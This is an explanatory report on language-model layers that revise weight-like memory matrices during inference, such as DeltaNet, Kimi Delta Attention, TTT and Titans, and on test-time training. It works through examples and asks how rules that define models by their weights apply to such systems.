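# AI Architectures That Update Their Parameters During Inference, and Rules That Define Models by Their Weights

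## Weights, activations and why rules depend on the difference

A neural network uses two kinds of numbers to calculate an output, such as an answer, from an input, such as a question. Weights, also called parameters, are set during training and determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Activations are temporary numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input. In most systems the two are easy to tell apart, because the weights stay fixed once the model is in use and the activations are computed anew for each request. Some newer architectures make the distinction harder to draw because, while producing an output, they change numbers that work like weights.

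Suppose a legislature bans deployed AI systems from changing their own weights. Common Dreams, in *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, reported in late September 2026 that US Representative Ro Khanna wanted something similar, at least a temporary ban on AI that can improve itself without human input. Now consider Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses a type of layer called Kimi Delta Attention, according to Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 of these layers among the 93 in the part of the model that handles text. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026, and the model's successor of 4 November, K3.1 Pro, also has 69.

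Each of these layers holds a matrix, a grid of numbers, which it revises at every token (a word or piece of a word). *One Token, Many Lessons* (Song and Chen, 2026) describes the revision as a step of gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, applied after the older contents have been partly faded. An answer of 500 tokens would then involve 69 × 500 = 34,500 gradient steps, not counting those for the question's tokens.

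It is unclear whether Kimi K3 has broken the rule, because the file that Moonshot released is the same after the answer as before it, yet the model has taken thousands of learning steps. The word "learning" also needs some caution. *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, a paper on the same family of layers, calls this interpretation "one compelling view" of them. *OSDN* (2026) gives two equivalent interpretations of the simpler DeltaNet layer from which Kimi's descends: gradient descent, or an older rule that strengthens the link between things that occur together and corrects for error. The arithmetic is identical under both, so a rule that depends on whether a system "trains" itself would need to specify which description counts.

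Kimi K3 is not unusual in using such layers. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* describes a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, that has about three layers of a closely related kind for every ordinary attention layer.

### One small layer in numbers

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output, and the weights 0.5 and 1. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, so the input (2, 1) gives 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. This output is an activation. It depends on the input, the next layer uses it as input, and the computer can discard it once the calculation is over. The input (1, 3) gives a different activation, 3.5, but the weights are still 0.5 and 1. A full network stacks many such layers, with far more numbers in each and a simple non-linear function between them. The calculation from the input through all the layers to the output is called the forward pass.

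Training needs a measure of how wrong the output was, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is near zero if that probability was close to one and large if the probability was small. For the toy layer, we can use half the squared error. If the correct output for (2, 1) was 3, the layer's output of 2 has an error of 1 and a loss of 0.5.

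The gradient has one entry for each weight, and the entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Here each entry works out as (output − target) × input, which gives

(2 − 3) × (2, 1) = (−2, −1).

Both entries of the gradient are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. A gradient step multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights go from (0.5, 1) to (0.7, 1.1). The same input now gives 0.7 × 2 + 1.1 × 1 = 2.5, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Training a large model takes a very large number of these steps over a very large amount of text.

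The step also changed the output for the input (1, 3), which played no part in the correction. It used to give 3.5 and now gives 0.7 × 1 + 1.1 × 3 = 4. A changed weight affects every later input unless someone restores the old value, whereas a changed activation affects only the calculation it belongs to. This is a fair reason for a regulator to care about weights in particular, but the possibility of restoring the old value complicates that reasoning for the newer architectures.

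A DeltaNet layer does this same calculation during a forward pass. Song and Chen write its loss as half the squared distance between the layer's prediction and a target, as above, but with a matrix in place of the two weights. The model computes both the input and the target from the current token, so nobody outside the model supplies the target.

The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, instead keeps information about earlier text in a store called the KV cache. For every token, each attention layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, a key that serves as a label and a value that carries the content. When the next token arrives, the layer compares a third list, that token's query, with all the stored keys and returns a mixture of the values in which those with the closest-matching keys count most.

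In the toy example, the layer could instead have stored the pair with key (2, 1) and value 3, leaving its two weights unchanged. If that is the only pair in the cache, a later query of (2, 1) returns exactly 3, whereas the gradient step reached only 2.5. But the cache takes up more memory as the text gets longer. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a list that grows with the text, so the work for each new token grows as well. After 1,000 tokens the cache holds 1,000 pairs, while a layer that takes gradient steps still holds only its two weights and has to compress all the text into them. For a model like Kimi K3, which accepts up to a million tokens at once, using gradient steps instead of a cache saves a lot of memory and computation. Kimi K3 uses both methods, since by Raschka's account the 24 layers that are not Kimi Delta Attention look back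 over all the preceding text.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by the prompt, with the base weights unchanged. The base weights are those in the released model file, from which every use starts. For example, a model may answer in the style of a guide that the user pasted into the chat. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) makes the same distinction: when ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded document, it looks up information in its context, and its weights stay the same. Kimi K3's adjustment to a prompt also fits the definition, because Moonshot's file does not change. But part of the mechanism is a gradient step, so calling it in-context learning leaves open whether anything like a weight has changed.

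### What a frozen model file makes possible

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual life cycle of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. At the freeze, the developer stops training, and every conversation from then on starts from the same weights. To use customer feedback, the developer trains a new version, tests it and deploys it in place of the old one.

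Once its weights are frozen, a model is, for practical purposes, a set of files. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes the download for its Qwen3.5-9B as "model weights and configuration files" and lists several programs that can run them. Anyone who downloads the files can run the same model on suitable hardware.

Testing depends on this. A government institute receives a model from its developer, runs its tests on it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model. The report tells the public something about the product because the model in the test and the model on sale are the same object. Copying is exact as well, so a developer can load one file onto thousands of machines and the report covers all of them. (The answers can still vary, since most services pick each word partly at random and add instructions of their own to the prompt. What stays the same is the set of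 numbers from which each answer starts.)

An inspector can also check that the file is unchanged without repeating any tests. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight will, in practice, produce a different string. If the institute recorded the string for the file it tested, it can later compare that string with the one for the file in the data centre. This check requires access to the file, which customers of a hosted service do not have. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says there is little transparency about how often developers update the models behind these services.

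Lawmakers can attach duties to a model's weight file or to the process that produced it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by US Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026), defines an AI model as a "set of parameter values or weights". *Article II*, the definitions article of a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, defines a training run as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods. Both are weight-based definitions, meaning that they identify a model, its training or its modification by the model's weights or by changes to them.

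The two draft texts already lead to different conclusions about Kimi K3. An inspector who hashes the file before and after a day of service gets the same hash both times, which suggests one unchanged set of weights. But during that day, the matrices in 69 layers change at every token of every conversation, by a method that Song and Chen call gradient descent. Whether the model's parameters have changed depends on whether those matrices count as "parameters", which cannot be determined by hashing the file.

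### Memory-layer, restored and kept updates

Test-time training covers methods that take learning steps on the current input, or on data derived from it, before or while answering. The resulting changes last for very different lengths of time, depending on the method.

A *memory-layer update* is a change to fast weights, which are numbers that a layer uses like weights but rewrites as it reads the input. The architecture makes such a change on every input. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) distinguishes fast weights from slow weights, which make up the rest of the network and stay fixed while the model is in use. In the design of *ParaTTT* (2026), the memory adds a changing part to a fixed, trained part, and the changing part resets to zero at the start of every sequence. If the toy layer worked this way, its weights would go from (0.5, 1) to (0.7, 1.1)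 while it read one user's text and would start at (0.5, 1) again for the next user's.

A *restored update* is a change to a model's ordinary weights for one input or task, after which the operator puts the base weights back. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) illustrates the weight change with a deliberately crude language model, a transformer without attention layers, which has no memory of earlier tokens. At each token, the model takes a gradient step on its own weights and then predicts the next token with the updated weights. Reloading the initial weights before the next text would complete the restored update. *GradLev* (2026) traces updates of this sort to work from 2018 under the name "dynamic evaluation".

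A *kept update* is a change to parameters that carries over to later, separate inputs. With a kept update in the toy layer, the second user would start from (0.7, 1.1) and get 4 for the input (1, 3), where the first user would have got 3.5 before the correction. A January 2026 article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from the ones that the evaluators tested. According to the article, learning of this kind had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models.

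The term *temporary update* covers the memory-layer update and the restored update, but not the kept update. All three can look the same halfway through an answer. An observer who read the toy layer's two numbers at that point would find 0.7 and 1.1 in each case. To tell which kind of update it was, the observer would also need to know what the released file contains and what the operator does when the answer is finished.

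Few authors have argued directly about whether temporary updates erase the line between weights and activations. There are five possible views, some of which have been stated explicitly, while others follow from a definition or theorem written for a different purpose. The first is that temporary updates are activations, so a model that makes them has not changed its weights. The second is that weights and activations differ only in degree, so there was never a sharp line to erase. The third is that any update after testing makes a different model, however briefly the update lasts. The fourth is that the only thing that matters is whether the update is kept. The fifth is that rules should not refer to weights at all.

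## Memory layers that learn while they read

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) traces the idea behind memory-layer updates to a 1992 paper in which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fast weights as a writable memory and an alternative to recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries information between steps in its hidden state, a list of activations. Weights offer more room, because a list of 100 activations holds 100 numbers, while the connections between 100 inputs and 100 outputs hold 10,000. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) cites Ba and colleagues (2016) for later work on fast weights, and Schlag and colleagues (2021) for interpreting linear transformers, which add all their key-value pairs into one matrix and so need no growing cache, as fast-weight systems. Researchers were calling this kind of memory "weights" long before legislators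 began to define a model by its weights.

### The test-time-training layer

In 2024 Sun and colleagues built a layer whose memory is itself a small model, which the layer trains on the text it is processing. They named it the test-time-training (TTT) layer. In the simplest version the small model is a single matrix W, and each token goes through four steps:

1. The layer multiplies the token's numbers, x_t, by three fixed matrices to get a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t, much as an ordinary attention layer does.
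2. It multiplies the key by the current matrix, W_(t−1), and compares the result with the value. The loss is ℓ = ‖W_(t−1) k_t − v_t‖², the squared distance between the two.
3. It takes one gradient step, W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss.
4. It multiplies the query by the new matrix and passes the result, z_t = W_t q_t, to the rest of the network.

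The loss in step 2 is a reconstruction loss. The key and the value are two partial views of the same token, and the loss is low when W can rebuild the value from the key.

These steps form the inner loop. The outer loop is the developer's training before release. It sets everything in the four steps except the changing matrix: the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries, the starting matrix W_0, and the formula for each token's learning rate. It also sets the weights of all the other layers. To train all of these, the developer runs the inner loop on ordinary training text and then works backwards through its gradient steps, which Sun and colleagues describe as taking gradients of gradients. As usual, the aim is to predict the next token better. The developer therefore decides in advance what kind of information the layer will store from the user's text.

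Sun and colleagues introduce W as the weights of a model, but later in the same paper they write that in the outer loop it is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Both descriptions are correct, because W is a parameter of the small model inside the layer and a hidden state of the network around it.

### Two tokens worked through

Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix that starts at zero, and the learning rate is 1/2. The gradient of the loss is 2(Wk − v)kᵀ, where Wk − v is the error. Multiplying the error by kᵀ multiplies each entry of the error by each entry of the key, which gives a matrix of the same shape as W. The 2 and the 1/2 cancel, so each step subtracts (Wk − v)kᵀ from W.

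Token A has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1). Since W is zero, it returns (0, 0) for this key, and the error is (0, −1). The grid, row by row, is [[0, 0], [−1, 0]]. Subtracting it gives

W = [[0, 0], [1, 0]].

Key A now returns (0, 1), which is exactly A's value.

Token B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 0). W returns (0, 0.6) for key B, because that key points partly in the same direction as key A. The error is (−1, 0.6) and the grid is [[−0.6, −0.8], [0.36, 0.48]]. Subtracting it gives

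W = [[0.6, 0.8], [0.64, −0.48]].

Key B now returns the correct value, (1, 0). But key A returns (0.6, 0.64) instead of (0, 1), because writing B changed what the matrix stores for A. The size of this error depends on how much the two keys overlap, which here is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If key B had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and key A would still return (0, 1). A 2 × 2 matrix has room for only two keys without overlap, so writing a third token would usually change what at least one of the first two returns.

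Taking the steps one after another is slow on chips that specialise in large matrix multiplications, so Sun and colleagues group the tokens into batches of 16. They compute all 16 gradients from the matrix as it stood at the end of the previous batch. If A and B fell into the same batch, the layer would compute both gradients at W = 0 and end with [[0.6, 0.8], [1, 0]]. Key B would then return (1, 0.6), because the step for B no longer removes the 0.6 left by A. With the whole text as one batch, this layer computes the same thing as linear attention, which supports the view that temporary updates are activations. In a model of 125 million parameters, going from one batch of 2,048 tokens to batches of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

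Sun and colleagues also found a way to compute the outputs for all 16 tokens, and the matrix at the end of the batch, without forming the matrices in between. The outputs are the same, and training runs more than five times faster. This shortcut complicates any count of weight changes, because an inspector would count 16 updates per batch from the equations but only one from the contents of the chip's memory.

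Even so, the layer does learn in the literal sense. Sun and colleagues measured the reconstruction loss inside the 125-million-parameter model while it processed texts of 2,048 tokens. Each gradient step lowered the loss on the token it was computed from, and the updated matrix's advantage over the starting matrix W_0 grew as the text went on.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In TTT-Linear, the small model is one matrix, as above, plus some normalisation, and in TTT-MLP it is a two-layer network. On texts of about 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear did about as well as a transformer and as Mamba, a widely used recurrent design. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT versions did better than Mamba. On books of up to 32,000 tokens, both kept improving as they processed more text, as the transformer did, while Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. TTT-MLP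 made better use of long texts than TTT-Linear but moves more data in and out of memory. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the larger memories will be worth the extra running time.

### The delta rule in released models

The released models use a plainer layer than TTT-MLP. In DeltaNet, the matrix, here called S, changes at each token by the delta rule:

S_t = S_(t−1)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ,

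where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and β_t is a number that the layer computes from the token. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms with β_t gives

S_t = S_(t−1) − β_t (S_(t−1) k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ.

This is the step from the worked example, with β_t as the learning rate, and at β_t = 1 it produces the same matrices for tokens A and B. Behrouz and colleagues derive it in the opposite direction, starting from half the squared error and reaching the delta rule after one gradient step. They credit the rule to Widrow and Hoff, who worked on adaptive circuits long before transformers. Unlike plain addition, the delta rule removes the old value stored under a key before writing the new one.

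How well the word "learning" fits depends on β. For a key of length one, the error after the step is (1 − β) times the error before it. At β = 0 the matrix doesn't change, and at β = 1 the error vanishes. At β = 2 the error keeps its size but changes sign, so the loss is unchanged. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately allows values up to 2. Together with gates that can turn negative, these values let a layer rotate its stored contents, which helps it track things such as the order of objects after a series of swaps. The update at β = 2 is still a gradient step, but it would be odd to call it training because it doesn't reduce the error. Standard Kimi Delta Attention uses a narrower range, in which no correction increases the error on the current token.

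Released models also add a gate, which fades the matrix a little before each correction. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole matrix by one number. With a gate of 0.9 just before token B, the matrix in the worked example would shrink to [[0, 0], [0.9, 0]]. After the correction, key B would still return (1, 0), but key A would return (0.6, 0.576), slightly weaker than without the gate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) has a separate gate for each coordinate of the key, so it can fade some stored material faster than the rest. The Kimi Team's report *Kimi Linear* presents KDA as an extension of Gated DeltaNet with finer gating.

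Both layers are now common in large open models. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next in September 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, according to Hugging Face. Raschka's *Hybrid Attention* describes the largest Qwen3.5 model as 15 groups of four layers, each with three layers of Gated DeltaNet and one of ordinary attention, the same three-to-one mix as in Qwen3-Next. Qwen3.6 has the same architecture, according to Hugging Face. Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from 2025, was the smaller forerunner of Kimi K3. KDA has since spread beyond Moonshot to GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. vLLM's guide to running the model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the same mixture of layers.

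| Model | Type of delta-rule layer | Delta-rule layers | Other attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | Gated DeltaNet | 45 | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | KDA | 20 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | KDA | 69 | 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA | 34 | 11 |

The list is not complete. Siems and colleagues say that 2026 models from Upstage and inclusionAI also use KDA. The website gmagazine, a weaker source, reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one layer of another kind.

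In all four rows, the delta-rule layers outnumber the others by about three to one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes its figures for Kimi K3 from the released configuration file and notes that the proportion hardly changed from Kimi Linear, although K3 has 58 times as many parameters. The memories are small. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a KDA memory in K3 is one 128 × 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers, for each head (a layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own keys and values). A rule that counted delta-rule updates as changes to a model's weights would therefore apply to most of the attention layers in ordinary open models that people already download, including the small Qwen3.5 models.

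### Titans: surprise, momentum and forgetting

Behrouz and colleagues, who work at Google Research, proposed a more elaborate memory. Theirs can be a network of several layers, and in place of the single gradient step it uses two equations:

S_t = η_t S_(t−1) − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_(t−1); x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_(t−1) + S_t.

M is the memory's weights, and S is now the change to make to them. The loss ℓ is the same squared distance between prediction and value as in the TTT layer. The layer computes the numbers θ_t, η_t and α_t from the current token, using formulas that the outer loop has fixed.

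The gradient ∇ℓ, which Behrouz and colleagues call "surprise", is large when the memory predicts a token's value badly and zero when the prediction is perfect. In the worked example, if token B came up again immediately, the error and the gradient would both be zero. The term refers only to this arithmetic and is an analogy with human memory, in which unexpected events are easier to remember.

According to Behrouz and colleagues, when a memory is updated by the gradient alone, the gradient may become very small after a few large steps, and the memory then misses related material that follows a surprising passage. The term η_t S_(t−1) addresses this by repeating part of the previous change, a technique called momentum. The forgetting gate α_t fades the old contents, as in Gated DeltaNet. Suppose one entry of M is 0.8, its last change was 0.8, and the new token's gradient is zero. With η =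 0.5 and α = 0.1, the new change is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.12. A plain TTT layer would have left it at 0.8.

Behrouz and colleagues show that these equations reduce to Gated DeltaNet when the memory is a single matrix and η is zero, so the Qwen models already run a simplified form of the Titans update.

Titans also has a "persistent memory", a set of learned lists of numbers that the model places in front of every input. The outer loop sets these numbers, which hold general knowledge about the task. They come with the model file and do not change during use. The "long-term memory" does change during use, and it lasts only as long as the operator keeps it.

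Behrouz and colleagues attach the changing memory to a transformer in three ways:

- *Memory as a context* cuts the text into segments. For each segment, the model looks up related material in the memory and places it, with the persistent tokens, in front of the segment. Attention then processes all of this together, and its output updates the memory before the next segment.
- *Memory as a gate* runs the memory alongside attention that covers only the most recent tokens, and a gate mixes the two results.
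- *Memory as a layer* puts the memory first and feeds its output into the attention layer. Most earlier hybrid models use this arrangement.

The experiments covered models of 170 million to 760 million parameters. At the largest size, the memory without attention reached a perplexity of 20.04 on Wikipedia text, against 21.18 for Gated DeltaNet, 24.17 for TTT and 25.21 for a transformer. Adding attention improved this further, to 18.61 with memory as a gate. On a set of language and common-sense tests, the context and gate versions both averaged 52.5 per cent, against 48.6 for the transformer. Behrouz and colleagues write that all three versions beat the two existing hybrids they compared, but in their results at this size, memory as a layer averaged 50.9 per cent, slightly below the hybrids' 51.0 and 51.4.

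The largest differences came in tests where a model has to find one piece of information in a long stretch of irrelevant text. In the version hardest for rival designs, with 16,000 tokens of text, TTT, DeltaNet and Mamba2 all scored zero. The Titans memory alone scored 80.6 per cent and the memory-as-a-context version scored 95.2 per cent, although training had used only 4,000 tokens at a time. In a harder test, which requires combining facts from different parts of a very long document, a small Titans model did better than GPT-4. But the Titans model was trained further for that test, whereas GPT-4 was tested as a general-purpose model, so the result is weak evidence about their overall ability.

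Behrouz and colleagues also tested the design with one part removed or simplified at a time. Accuracy in the long-text test fell from 92.68 per cent to 85.34 with a single matrix in place of the multi-layer memory, to 85.60 without the forgetting gate, and to 87.12 without momentum. Removing the persistent tokens made almost no difference (92.49).

In their preprint, Behrouz and colleagues claim that Titans can handle more than two million tokens. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they omit that figure and call the models "effective compared to baselines."

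It is unclear whether any deployed model uses a full Titans memory, with momentum and several layers. The open models in the table do not, because their memories are single matrices updated by a gated delta rule. Outsiders usually can't check what the layers contain in commercial models whose files are private.

### Independent tests of Titans

Behrouz and colleagues said they would release their code, but Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) found no official version and had to build their own for *Titans Revisited*. The original paper left several choices unclear, including whether predictions should come from the last segment or from all of them, and how many attention heads and layers the models had. Di Nepi and colleagues also point out that the original experiments never isolated the effect of updating the memory at test time, so part of the gain could have another cause.

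Their results support the memory more than the complete architecture. They mostly tested memory as a context, on three tasks:

- In predicting hidden words in news articles, Titans was about level with a conventional model: 5.51 per cent accuracy against 5.58, though slightly ahead on a second measure. Without the memory, accuracy fell to 5.23 per cent.
- In predicting which film a user would watch next, the memory raised the ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but the established model, BERT4Rec, still did marginally better at 0.45.
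- In forecasting temperatures in electrical transformers, the memory alone had an average squared error of 0.487, against 0.493 for the best rival. Behrouz and colleagues had reported 0.420 on the same data, which Di Nepi and colleagues did not reach.

They attribute the remaining gap mainly to cutting the text into segments, which prevents attention across segment boundaries. The memory makes up for part of that loss, and larger segments gave better results but required more computation.

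Hardware limits kept these tests small, with segments of 32 to 128 tokens in most runs and whole inputs of at most 512. They therefore did not test the claims about very long texts, where the original results were most striking. The differences between models on the word-prediction task are also too small to be strong evidence, and every model was right only about once in twenty attempts.

Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, tested the memory in another setting and with a different unofficial version of the code. Their model had to read ten instructions, wait, and then repeat them in order. A perfect score was 0, and guessing scored about −9. The model got everything right when each instruction came with an identifying number that appeared again when it was time to repeat that instruction. When it received only a signal to begin, it scored between −5.6 and −5.8. Waide and Lieck's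 explanation is that the model has to produce a query close to the key an instruction was stored under to recover it, and the identifying number makes this easy.

In their tests, the memory could bridge gaps 20 times longer than the attention window. They think the approach's largest limitation is probably forgetting, in which new material damages old. This happened to token A when the layer wrote token B, and larger memories only postpone it.

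### When the memory returns to its starting values

Whether this learning counts as temporary depends on when the memory resets. In the simple code in Sun and colleagues' paper, one line resets it. For each sequence, the layer creates a new small model with the same starting value, W_0, trains it token by token, and discards it when the sequence ends, so nothing from one text carries over to the next. Waide and Lieck also reset the memory during training, starting every episode from its learned initial state.

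*ATLAS* (2025), a later design in the Titans line, uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training" because skills normally don't carry over to a new, independent text "once the memory is cleared".

Titans can also clear the memory in the middle of a text. When the forgetting gate α_t is close to 1, the layer erases almost all the old contents. But the layer computes α_t from the text, so the gate does not guarantee that one user's information will be gone before the next user arrives. The program that runs the model has to ensure that.

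In all of these designs, the reset is separate from the update equation. Sun and colleagues' code has a line that creates the small model at the start of each sequence. If a programmer moved that line so that it ran only once, when the system started, W would carry over from user to user. The layer would then make kept updates with the same base weights and update rule. An inspector could detect the change only by reading the code that runs the model or by testing whether earlier conversations affect later ones.

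The operator also partly controls the length of a sequence. Kimi K3's million tokens could cover a long task by an AI agent, and its memory matrices would keep changing throughout. Because these matrices never grow, the layers that use them don't limit the sequence's length. K3's limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the growing caches of the other 24 layers.

A little evidence shows what happens when the updates continue well beyond one text. Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of their Titans model and kept updating only the memory for 50 passes over a collection of news articles. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and slowly got worse with more passes. They suggest that the frozen part of the network, which produces the keys and values, no longer matched the memory as it changed. They tested one small model, an unofficial version of Titans, so the result may not hold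 for larger ones. But it gives some reason to doubt that an operator could build a system that improves with use merely by leaving out the memory layer's reset.

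## Adjusting a model's ordinary weights for one input and then restoring them

These methods temporarily change weights that the model also uses for everything else, such as recognising a dog or producing a grammatical sentence, whereas a memory layer updates only a matrix reserved for that purpose. The older methods change the weights for one image or one puzzle at a time. Some newer ones change them about every thousand tokens while a language model processes a text.

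### Ten gradient steps on one image

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) deals with image-recognition networks, which do badly on blurred or noisy photographs when they were trained on clear ones. (Yu Sun was also the first author of the 2024 paper on the TTT layer.) A noisy photograph met in use has no label saying what it shows, so the network has no correct answer to learn from. The 2019 method therefore adds a second task for which the correct answer is always known. A program rotates the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle.

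The network has the shape of a Y. Both tasks share the early layers, after which one branch names the object and the other predicts the angle. The developer first trains the whole network on both tasks. In use, each image then goes through four steps:

1. The program makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of the image and rotates them.
2. It takes a gradient step on the shared layers to lower the loss on the rotation task, and repeats this with fresh copies until it has taken ten steps.
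3. The object branch, which has not changed, classifies the image using the updated shared layers.
4. The program discards the updated layers and starts the next image from the original ones.

On video frames from seven classes of object, this raised accuracy from 42.4 per cent to 45.2, compared with the same network held fixed. Accuracy rose from 66.7 per cent to 77.8 on ships and from 15.5 to 21.6 on dogs, but stayed at 70.2 on aeroplanes. Sun and colleagues point out that rotation is a less meaningful task for aeroplanes. This fits their theoretical analysis, in which the method helps when the gradients of the two tasks are correlated, so that a step that makes the network better at judging angles also tends to make it better at naming objects.

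They also tested an online version that leaves out the fourth step, so the updates are kept. Each image starts from the weights left by the previous one, and the program takes one gradient step per image instead of ten. On a stream of 50,000 corrupted images, this more than tripled the accuracy of the ordinary network for many types of corruption, and accuracy was still rising at the end of the stream. On uncorrupted images, accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. These results depend on the corruption staying the same or changing gradually from image to image. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* reports a similar result from robotics, where test-time training on a robot's video stream gave a much larger improvement when researchers did not reset the model.

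In both versions, the updated layers have the same shape as the originals, so an operator could save them as a new model file after any image. The standard version discards them because it treats each image as unrelated to the last.

### Training on a puzzle's own examples

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models solving puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Unlike the photographs, a puzzle comes with some correct answers, so the model can train on those directly.

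A puzzle with three example pairs can supply three exercises. In each one, the program hides the answer to one pair, leaves the other two pairs in the prompt, and trains the model to produce the hidden answer. It then adds altered copies of the exercises for more data. Rotating every grid in a puzzle by 90 degrees, for example, would give a new puzzle with a known answer. After training, the model receives all three pairs in its prompt and attempts the real question. It therefore uses the examples twice, once through changed weights and once through in-context learning.

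Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, call the resulting improvements on ARC "remarkable" and try to explain why such training helps when the model can already see the examples. They analyse a much simpler case, a single layer of linear attention that has to learn a linear rule from noise-free examples. Suppose the rule has d unknown numbers, the prompt contains n examples, and the model takes one gradient step, of the best possible size, on k further examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the error before the step is about d/(n + d), and the step lowers it by about

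k/(k + d) × (d/(n + d))³.

With 100 examples in the prompt, 100 for training and 100 unknowns, the error falls by about an eighth, from 0.5 to about 0.44. With 300 examples in the prompt, the error starts at 0.25 and falls by less than 0.01. In this model, changing the weights helps most when the prompt has few examples, as in ARC. A single linear layer is far simpler than a real language model, but Gozeten and colleagues found similar behaviour in a GPT-2 architecture. They also found that TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, needed only a fifth to a third as many examples to do equally well with test-time training.

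Their analysis also shows that an operator could keep such a change by storing very little data. One gradient step in this model adds a rank-one matrix, in which every entry is the product of one number from a first list and one from a second. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix has a million entries, but the two lists together have only 2,000 numbers.

How much to train on each puzzle remains a research question. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a controlled study of two systems, VARC and TRM, concludes that the amounts of pretraining and test-time training both matter. These methods normally reset the model after each puzzle. An operator could save the trained weights, but they would be adapted to that puzzle's rule, and the next puzzle has a different rule.

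### Rewriting a transformer's layers as it reads

Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The MLPs hold much of the general knowledge the model acquired in training. Three recent designs change some of these MLPs while the model is in use.

| Design | Weights that change | When they change | When the base weights return | What an operator could save |
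|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-E2E | One MLP in each of the last quarter of the blocks | About every 1,000 tokens | Before the next text | The changed MLPs |
| In-Place TTT | The last matrix of the MLP in every sixth layer | After each chunk (512 or 1,024 tokens worked best) | At the end of the document | The changed matrices, or the sum of the changes |
| TTT-NTP | The last matrix of the MLP in selected layers | Once per prompt | After the answer | One change per matrix |

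*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* presents TTT-E2E, whose full version is a transformer in which attention covers only the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. The model can retain information from earlier tokens only in its MLPs. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on the ordinary next-token loss, so a text of 128,000 tokens involves about 128 steps. The attention layers stay fixed because changing them made training unstable. Each block that changes also has a second, fixed MLP, which protects knowledge from the original training. The model also learns from its own output, taking a gradient step once it has written about 1,000 tokens.

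In a version with 760 million parameters, the changing part holds 88 million of them, or about 12 per cent. A service that handled many texts at once would need a separate copy of that part for each text.

At 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E predicted long texts better than a transformer with full attention and processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times faster. At 760 million parameters, the design without gradient steps had a loss of 2.825, almost the same as an ordinary transformer's 2.827. The gradient steps lowered the loss to 2.805, which corresponds to about 2 per cent lower perplexity.

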